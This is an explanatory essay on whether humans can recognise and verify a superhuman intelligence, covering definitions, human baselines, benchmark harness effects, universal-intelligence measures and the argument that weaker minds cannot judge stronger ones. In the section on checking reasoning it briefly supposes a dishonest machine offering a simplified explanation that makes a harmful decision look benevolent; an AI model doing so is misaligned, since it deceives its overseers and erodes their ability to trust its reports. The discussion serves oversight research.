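# Can humans tell when an intelligence is superhuman? What can and cannot be verified about minds that exceed our own

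## What does it mean to call an intelligence superhuman?

A superhuman intelligence performs better than humans at some intellectual task, or at nearly all of them. People use the term both for chess programs that no grandmaster can beat and for hypothetical machines that would outdo the human mind in almost everything. Some people hold that humans could never verify that an intelligence is superhuman. They argue that judging a piece of reasoning requires understanding it, and that understanding reasoning above the human level requires a mind at least that good.

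Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, defends a weaker version of this claim, which covers many tasks rather than all of them. He argues that AI systems are nearing superintelligence in more and more areas and that "we probably won't know when it happens", because the people who test these systems usually measure them against human answers. He makes exceptions for some domains, since chess programs can play each other, mathematicians can check a proof, and anyone can count car accidents. How far either claim holds depends first on what "superhuman" means and which humans one has in mind.

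### Which humans?

The statistician I. J. Good gave the older of the two standard definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He added that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the other in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills.

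Both men required the machine to outdo the best individuals by a wide margin, but not to outdo all people working together. Bostrom wrote that a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence, even though it can do things that no single person can, because it is not an intellect and does much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a higher standard in mind when they wrote of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

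A system is superhuman at a task if it performs better than a stated human baseline, meaning the people it is compared with. Without a baseline, "superhuman" can mean almost anything from mildly useful to vastly more capable than any person. "Superintelligence" is best kept for a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual tasks.

The average person is the lowest of the usual baselines. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers reply that most people would fail too. Their reply is fair, but it means a system could be superhuman by this baseline and still disappoint its buyers.

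The "average" human also depends on who is sampled, so the same score can count as above or below "human level". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and access to tools. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose using the whole world population instead. They criticize AI researchers for tending to compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowdworkers.

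Experts are a harder baseline to beat, though not a perfect one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, drew its human baseline from skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On the two longer sets of tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or about half. Similarly, Romero and colleagues cite AI systems that score 85 to 88 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions, on which specialists average about 70 percent. Those systems are superhuman compared with the average specialist, but the figures don't show whether they would beat the best specialist or a group of specialists who could consult one another.

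The best person at a task is hard to find and harder to recruit. Burnell and colleagues note that one could require a system to match the highest score in the human sample, but they are wary of this because it is difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum. They add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. For example, the top scorer in a random sample of a thousand people would, on average, rank below about 0.1% of the population, or roughly eight million of the world's eight billion people.

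A machine can be superhuman compared with any single person but not compared with humanity as a whole, which is the most demanding baseline. Yampolskiy suggests that if someone combined the abilities of existing programs in one agent, it would on average outperform any single person across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". He calls the claim about single people somewhat controversial, and it is, because an average over all possible problems includes a vast number that nobody has any reason to solve.

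This can matter in law. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and the representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, apply the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* drops "match" and speaks of most domains. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions only a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. None of these wordings names the humans. If they are average adults, the summary's version would catch a machine that merely equals an ordinary person at a wide range of tasks, which is nowhere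 near what Bostrom meant. (All three also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, a criterion that needs no comparison of intellects.)

President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a usage that has nothing to do with any baseline. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term means the same as the old one for now.

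### One task or nearly all

Machines that outperform humans at a single task are common and have existed for some time. A pocket calculator is better at multiplication than any unaided human, but nobody considers it a great mind. Yampolskiy lists stranger programs that each do one thing people can't, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing or predicting a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a picture of the retina.

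Good and Bostrom had general superiority in mind, which is harder to define. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plot how a system compares with a human sample on each. A system might lie above the human median on all ten, or far above it on nine and below it on the tenth. In the second case, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before calling the system superior overall.

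"All tasks" is also ambiguous, because it can mean only the tasks humans can do, as in Good's definition, or include tasks they can't. Yampolskiy, drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, points out that intelligence tests designed for humans contain only tasks humans can do. He borrows an example of a task they can't do from Yann LeCun. If a surgeon randomly rewired the million fibres of a baby's optic nerve, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the scrambled signal would carry the same information. Outperforming humans at every task on every human test would therefore not show how a machine compares with them on other tasks.

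Even a single task covers many different cases. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of the chess computer Deep Blue that can defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. It is unclear whether this system is good at chess, and either an average score or a headline about beating the champion would hide the inconsistency.

### What a score stands for

Burden uses mazes to distinguish performance from capability. Performance is what a system did on a given test, such as the share of mazes it solved, while capability is what it could do, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. An evaluator can observe performance but has to infer capability, which takes some knowledge of how hard the mazes were. A system that solves 80 percent is probably better than one that solves 50 percent, but if the mazes were trivial, neither is very capable. Two systems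 that both solve 99 percent may differ a great deal in ways the test was too easy to show. Low scores can also mislead. In Burden's example, a dog would get nothing right on a written intelligence test, in part because it cannot read.

Any score also depends on some notion of a right answer, and a few of the terms involved are easy to confuse. Suppose a village fair offers a prize for guessing the number of beans in a jar. The actual number of beans is the ground truth, whether or not anyone has counted them. The organiser counts the beans and writes her total on a slip of paper. That total is the answer key, the answer that the contest treats as correct. If she miscounted, the key is wrong and a perfect guess will lose. Her nephew compares the guesses with the slip, which makes him the judge, the one who decides whether an answer is acceptable. In AI testing, the judge may be a person, a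 program or another model. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger system.

Now suppose a visitor guesses 1,150 in the morning and 1,300 in the afternoon. We know that at least one of his guesses is wrong without opening the jar. If he had said 1,150 both times, he might have been right, or he might have made the same mistake twice. Asking him twice is therefore a one-sided test, because it can prove that he made an error but not that he was right.

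Manheim's worry starts with the gap between the answer key and the truth. Suppose an AI system finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. If the answer key consists of doctors' readings, the system loses a mark for a correct answer. The ground truth still exists, and may come to light a year later if the patient falls ill and somebody goes back to check.

Some questions may have no single objectively correct answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives moral permissibility as an example, and reports high levels of disagreement between people's judgements and the single "correct" answers in a suite of common AI tests. The paper recommends using people's actual responses as the answer key. This is sensible for the paper's purpose of finding out whether a machine is human-like, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a machine is better than humans,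 because the key would contain human mistakes.

### Fact, proof, evidence and distance

Verifying an answer, or a claim about a system, means establishing that it is correct, and people do this by proof, by checking or by watching what happens. Someone who says that humans can never verify that a mind is superhuman might mean that there is no fact to establish, that nobody can prove the fact, or that nobody can even have good evidence for it.

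If two strong chess players die without ever having met, there is plausibly still a fact about which of them would have won more games out of a thousand, even if no one can discover it. This is less clear for minds in general. If one mind is better at proofs and the other at conversation, there may be no fact about which is superior, and so nothing to prove, until someone says how to weigh the two abilities against each other.

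A strict proof leaves no room for error, and test results seldom meet that standard for a general ability. If a machine plays a hundred games against the best human, with no draws, it might win 60. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, the machine would still do at least that well about three times in a hundred. The chance of it winning all hundred would be less than one in 10^30. Because that chance isn't zero, even a hundred wins wouldn't strictly prove that the machine is the stronger player, but it would be odd to call the evidence poor. So even if superiority cannot be proved, it doesn't follow that humans must remain ignorant of it. People can also check a machine's proof line by line and establish that the theorem is true, but it would be a mistake to treat that as proof of a claim about the mind that found it.

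A fourth question is how far superior the machine is, and we may still know little about that even if we can answer the others confidently. Manheim notes that a grandmaster couldn't necessarily tell just from playing a chess program whether it was slightly or far better. A hundred straight wins wouldn't settle this either, since they could come from a machine that always wins or from one that wins 97% of its games over the long run, which would produce such a streak about one time in twenty.

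Romero and colleagues try to measure distance from human level on a common scale. They rate a task by the share *p* of the world population that could do it, and define its level as −log_B(*p*), where the base *B* sets the size of a step. With a base of 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3, and each further level makes success ten times rarer. The group estimates the shares by taking the results of school and reasoning tests and having language models extrapolate from the people tested to everyone else. This gives "above human level" a number, at least where some humans succeed. With the same base and a population of eight billion, a task that exactly one person can do would be at about level 9.9. For a task that nobody can do, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so the scale could not separate two machines that had both surpassed every human, even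 if they differed enormously.

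## Is there a single line between human and superhuman?

There can be a single line between human and superhuman only if people and machines both fall on a single scale. People who discuss AI often assume such a scale when they describe machines approaching the human level, reaching it and then passing it, as if intelligence were a single quantity like height. If intelligence is several quantities, each could have its own line, and a machine could be above some lines and below others.

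### One quantity or many

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He points out that nobody has a scientific way to rank animals as different as octopuses, parrots and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which most people couldn't do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks the same applies to machines, since a search engine has a better memory than any human, yet we don't call it superhuman because we can do many things it can't. He expects future machines to exceed us in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

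The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call an intelligence strange if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern, and they expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same domain. One of their examples is image-recognition software, which can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but mislabel a picture after a change too slight for people to see. Critics take such errors as proof that the software understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

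*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an AI agent that shows this unevenness on a single test, a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. In one run, the agent cleared 143 of 183 levels, and on 66% of those it needed no more moves than the human baseline. It therefore matched or beat the baseline on about half of all the levels and failed more than a fifth.

The main argument for a single scale is that people who do well on tests of one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation the g-factor, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that this is compatible with many separate abilities, and a popular view among psychologists is a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below.

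The correlation doesn't tell us much about machines, though. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this plainly doesn't show they have human-level general intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a program made only of routines for the usual types of IQ question, which could score respectably and be nearly useless at anything else. A single number summarizes a person tolerably well because human abilities tend to go together, but a machine's abilities may not.

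Even so, Kelly goes too far in calling the idea meaningless. His claim that no single entity will do everything better than we do is a prediction, and if it turned out to be false, "smarter than humans" would have an obvious meaning. He supports the prediction with the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, but that maxim applies to designs with the same resources. A modern laptop is lighter than one from 1995 and has a faster processor, more memory and a sharper screen. Kelly concedes at the end of the essay that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence.

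### Dominance and weights

One mind is better than another without qualification if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. This is called dominance. If neither mind dominates the other, their overall ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

Suppose humans score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three tasks, and an AI system scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
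|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| System | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.713 | 0.508 |

With equal weights, the system is ahead. If the third task counts for 60% of the total and the others for 20% each, the humans are ahead, although neither side's abilities have changed. As long as the first two tasks count equally, the humans move ahead when the third task's share passes about 42%. But if the system's score on the third task rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the system would dominate, and no choice of weights could put the humans ahead.

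Averages also depend on how each task is scored, since they treat a tenth of a point on one task as equal to a tenth of a point on another. Dominance avoids this problem too, because it only requires knowing who did better at each task.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem of how to weight cognitive tasks has no solution. They imagine someone who lists every type of task, weights them all and combines the results into one score. One such scheme, "Model X", might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The list of tasks is also a matter of choice. If somebody splits "language" into reading, writing and translation, an equal-weight average will count language three times.

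A system that outperforms humans on every task would rank above them in any sensible model, however the tasks are weighted. But this holds only once someone has specified which tasks to include.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list by including every environment a computer could simulate. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. An environment might be a game of chess or of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so no environment can outweigh the others just because its rewards are larger.

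There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

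An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

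Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A polynomial can also produce those four numbers and then 58, but we would think less of someone who answered 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor.

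The formula gives sensible results in some easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, since that program can learn a little in almost any environment. But nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition of intelligence and leave a practical test to later work.

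Others object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, an objection that, if right, makes Legg and Hutter's formula another Model X.

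Another problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. That matters little for something enormously complex, but it can matter a lot for the weights, because a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machines were simple.

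*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. (Marcus Hutter is an author of both papers.) AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

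Leike and Hutter show this with environments in which the first action determines all later reward. For example, an environment could give full reward forever to an agent that presses the left button first and no reward to one that presses the right button first. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the left button will score more than 0.999 and every agent that starts with the right will score less than 0.001, almost regardless of what they can do in other environments. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

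They also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads up to the first point where they choose different actions, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. Either agent can be made the winner this way, so even the most capable machine imaginable would do worse than a far less capable agent in some environments. An agent can therefore be ahead on every task only if the list of tasks is restricted, for example to the human intellectual activities in I. J. Good's definition.

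### Arbitrary or only vague

"Superhuman" in the general sense seems to be vague in the same way as "bald". Some men are clearly bald, but no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest, and anyone who insisted on one would have to pick it arbitrarily. An exact line between human and superhuman would also be arbitrary, but that doesn't make every comparison with humans arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If we can say that without agreeing on a metric, we should also be able to say in some cases that one mind is better overall. Suppose a system beats humans by 0.1 on 99 tasks and loses by 0.1 on one. Humans score higher overall only if that one task gets more than half of the total weight. Someone could choose such weights, but they would need a very good reason for the rest of us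 to accept them.

Leike and Hutter describe the reference machines in their proofs as unnatural, so their result doesn't show that reasonable people would disagree about every pair of agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter cite Markus Müller, who tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that no stable weighting of this kind exists. So we can't yet determine mathematically which weights are reasonable, and people have to argue about that case by case.

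The system in the table is harder to judge than the one that wins 99 tasks out of 100, because reasonable people might well disagree about whether the third task deserves more than 42% of the weight. Until they decide how much that task matters, even a far more intelligent judge who knew every score exactly couldn't say which was better overall.

How often this happens depends on how uneven AI systems remain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. That is plausible, but a different architecture only makes different strengths likely, and doesn't guarantee that humans will be better at anything.

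### One model, two scores

A system can also score above or below a human baseline on the same test, depending on the set-up. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

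The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The harness made more difference than the model's reasoning effort setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

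OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

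Whether Astra's two scores fall on different sides of the human line depends on which humans are used for comparison. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This excludes people who failed the level, so a player could match the baseline throughout only by completing every level. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each one. All ten participants who tried one game solved it, but only six of twelve solved another.

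OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored about 48%, much worse than the baseline. If that figure also holds for the non-public games on which ARC Prize tested Astra, which nobody has shown, then Astra beat the average tester on both harnesses. Compared with an imaginary player who completes every level in the median number of actions, Astra did much worse on the Standard harness and about the same on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize reports that in a Provider Adapter run at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, but not on the other 4%.

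There is a case for each harness. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the minimal interface. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems odd to compare them with a machine that isn't allowed to. Astra scored 62.7% without its memory and 99.9% with it. If the question is what Astra can do, the higher score is better evidence, because the model did play that well.

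Mixing the two leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same error.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. In another set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze-solving and combat programs for one of the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Anyone claiming that a system is superhuman at a task therefore has to state which humans it beat and what help each side had.

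### How far human ability goes

The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) write that "the precise limits of human cognition are not fully known". They wanted to make AI systems safer by holding them to human limits, which requires knowing those limits. The usual estimates of the brain's storage capacity, for example, run from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, so the highest is a hundred thousand times the lowest.

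They also argue that a complete account of human limits would be extremely hard to produce. It would have to cover which questions a human could answer in a given time and which answers a human would be likely to give. Anyone who had it could use it to build a machine that passes for human in any conversation. Producing the account is therefore at least as hard as building that machine, which many researchers regarded as equivalent to solving all of artificial intelligence.

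This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could draw the line between human and superhuman for all tasks at once. It matters much less for a single task, where researchers can watch people try. Even then, they learn only what those people did that day, not the most a human could ever do. The six participants who failed one of the ARC-AGI-3 games might have solved it if they had been given another afternoon.

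Nobody knows where humans would fall on universal intelligence, the most general of the proposed scales. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but found it hard to say how they would do in complex ones, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. They also wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score as well as humans.

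Uncertainty about the limits of human ability doesn't matter much when a system far outperforms the best humans. We don't know how fast a human could ever run, but we know that an express train is faster. The uncertainty matters when a system only slightly beats the best recorded human result, because a human might still do better.

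## Does the definition of superhuman make it impossible for humans to verify?

The difficulties so far concern systems close to the human level, or systems that are better than us at some things and worse at others. A more radical argument holds that humans could never recognise a superhuman mind, however far above us it was, because of what the word means. It goes as follows:

1. To judge that a mind is superior, one has to follow its reasoning.
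2. To follow reasoning of a given level, one has to be able to reason at that level.
3. A superhuman mind reasons above any level that humans reach.
4. Therefore, no human can judge that a mind is superhuman.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. If the premises are meant as general rules, at least one must be false, because the argument doesn't depend on the judge being human. If we replace "human" with "beginner", the same steps would show that no beginner at chess can know that a grandmaster plays better than he does, yet beginners do know this. The argument may still be right about some tasks, and to find out which, we have to see where the premises fail.

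### Plato and Schopenhauer

Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains a similar argument. Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks (at about 170a to 171c) how a person with only that kind of knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Questioning the doctor about knowledge in general would not help, because a doctor's expertise is in health and disease. The examiner would have to find out whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in cases of illness, and Critias agrees that nobody could do this without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, and that the same is true of other crafts.

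Socrates is attacking a definition of temperance, and his point is narrower than the modern argument. He requires the judge to have the same art as the person judged, but doesn't require them to be equally good at it, so a mediocre doctor might well recognise a brilliant one. His test also leaves out what happens to the patients. A layman can't tell whether a surgeon made the right cut, but he can see that most of one surgeon's patients recover and most of another's don't.

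Schopenhauer applied a similar idea to intelligence itself in *Parerga and Paralipomena* (1851). He wrote "Keiner kann über sich sehen", translated in the English *Counsels and Maxims* (section 23) as "No man can see over his own height". He explained that we can see in other people only as much as we have in ourselves, so a very stupid person will notice nothing in a great mind except its faults.

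Schopenhauer conflated two ideas. One is that a judge's own intelligence is a ceiling on what he can see in others. The other, which is clearer in the German, is that every estimate is the product of the judged person's worth and the judge's range of understanding. Suppose a judge with an ability of 5 meets two people with abilities of 7 and 9. If his ability is a ceiling, he will rate both at 5 and take them for his equals. If his estimate is a product, he will rate them at 35 and 45, which puts them in the right order. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a limited judge could still rank people more able than himself. The argument that humans cannot, by definition, verify superhuman intelligence works only if the judge's ability is a ceiling.

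### A proof about prediction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of a related claim. He argues that no person can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if the person knows its goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
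3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Chess shows why the step from predicting an intelligence to matching it is plausible. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who never wrote the story he most wanted to write, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

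The proof needs Arbital's qualification that the person must predict without a machine's help. Someone who has a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running the copy, even if they don't know the rules of chess, provided that the program contains no randomness.

The definition of "superhuman" is also a problem. Yampolskiy's own survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), lists the result as proven but not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it. They explain that the proof depends on a definition it never states, and that it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are still precise enough to use. If a superhuman player must choose better than any person in every position, no such player can exist, since even a beginner finds the right move when only one is legal. If it only has to choose better on average, the proof rules out only perfect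 prediction. A person might predict 95 out of every 100 of a program's moves and lose because of the other five.

The proof is about predicting a mind rather than judging it, so it would support the argument from definition only if predicting a superior mind were the only way to recognise one. But the proof also assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is equally smart. If that is right, people can instead judge a mind by its decisions and their results, without access to its reasoning.

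We can use prediction to rule out superiority, but not to establish it. If an unaided beginner can foresee every move a chess program makes, the program is no better at chess than she is. If she can't, the program may be better, or it may be playing at random. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another possibility, a system that is less competent than a human overall but unpredictable because it explores options humans find hard to think about. So failing to follow a machine's reasoning is not a sign that the machine is superior.

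### Expecting a win without foreseeing a move

*Vingean uncertainty*, another Arbital article, is named after the state of mind of someone dealing with a smarter agent. The stronger we think a chess program is, the less sure we are of its next move and the more sure we are that it will win. The article rejects the view that we are "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than our own.

It illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human opponent writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same against either player, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She would also assume that a strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason she missed, and that one by RandomBlue is probably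 just bad.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that one strong player is better than another. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky could predict either man's move only by guessing the best one, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because he expects Kasparov to win, and he could turn out to be wrong. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, when he can't predict the next turn but is confident of the destination.

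A reader objected in the comments that there is nothing strange about being able to predict a result but not the steps that lead to it. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader is right, so reliable results from unpredictable steps are not in themselves a mark of great intelligence. The difficulty of achieving the results also matters, and keeping a room at 20°C is much easier than beating grandmasters at chess.

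The same reader noted that we expect Kasparov to win because of his track record. Vingean uncertainty therefore explains how a person can coherently believe that a mind is superior without foreseeing what it will do, but the evidence for that belief has to come from somewhere else, such as past games or knowledge of how the player works. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to think that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. Neither kind of evidence requires anyone to follow the thinking behind a particular move.

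### Checking is often easier than finding

Following a piece of reasoning also does not always require the ability to produce it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8051 by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the 23rd prime. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication.

A shortcut for factoring 8051 is to write it as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Few people would think of this, but most people who remember some school algebra can follow it once they see it. Those who can't follow it can still multiply 83 by 97, and that check works no matter how the factors were found.

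Schopenhauer drew a similar distinction in *The World as Will and Representation*, in a passage quoted on the site WIST. He compares talent to a marksman who hits a target others can't reach, and genius to one who hits a target others can't even see. He says talent finds admirers at once because people can appreciate what they couldn't have done themselves. Genius also exceeds their ability to appreciate it, so they don't recognise it immediately, which leaves open that they might later. Factoring numbers would be a matter of talent in this sense, however good at it a machine became.

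The premise that a superhuman mind reasons above any level humans reach is doubtful too. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication, yet a patient student could work through its steps one by one. A machine that did fifty years of a good mathematician's work in a day would be superhuman by almost any standard, even if the mathematician could have taken every step. And if "superhuman" means better than the best individual, a group may still be able to follow what no single member could, for example by having ten specialists each check a tenth of a proof.

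Checking an argument step by step has its own limits. Suppose that, after a careful reading, each step still has one chance in a thousand of hiding a mistake, independently of the others. An argument of ten steps has about a 1% chance of containing a mistake, but an argument of a thousand steps has a 63% chance. More readers or a computer can reduce the risk, but a long enough argument may exceed what they can check. Some judgments don't divide into steps at all. An experienced diplomat may correctly predict that a treaty will fail but be unable to explain how she knows.

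The explanation a machine gives may also differ from the reasoning it used. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of a machine's decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. A person who can't follow that needs a simpler explanation, but many simple explanations will fit the same decision, and a dishonest machine could choose one that makes a harmful decision look benevolent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why the machine made its decision, but less of one for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct, since people can check a proof without knowing how the machine found it.

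A correct answer doesn't by itself show that a superior mind produced it. A child can give the factors of 8051 if she got that number by multiplying 83 by 97. Her answer is evidence of her ability to factor only if someone else chose the number.

### Comparing without understanding

Judging a mind superior does not always require following its reasoning. Suppose a shopkeeper loses the key to her safe and calls two locksmiths. One gives up after an hour, and the other opens the safe in a minute. The shopkeeper can tell who did better without knowing anything about locks. One success might be luck, but luck would be a poor explanation if the same thing happened with a dozen safes. People can judge ability the same way in chess and other tasks with measurable results.

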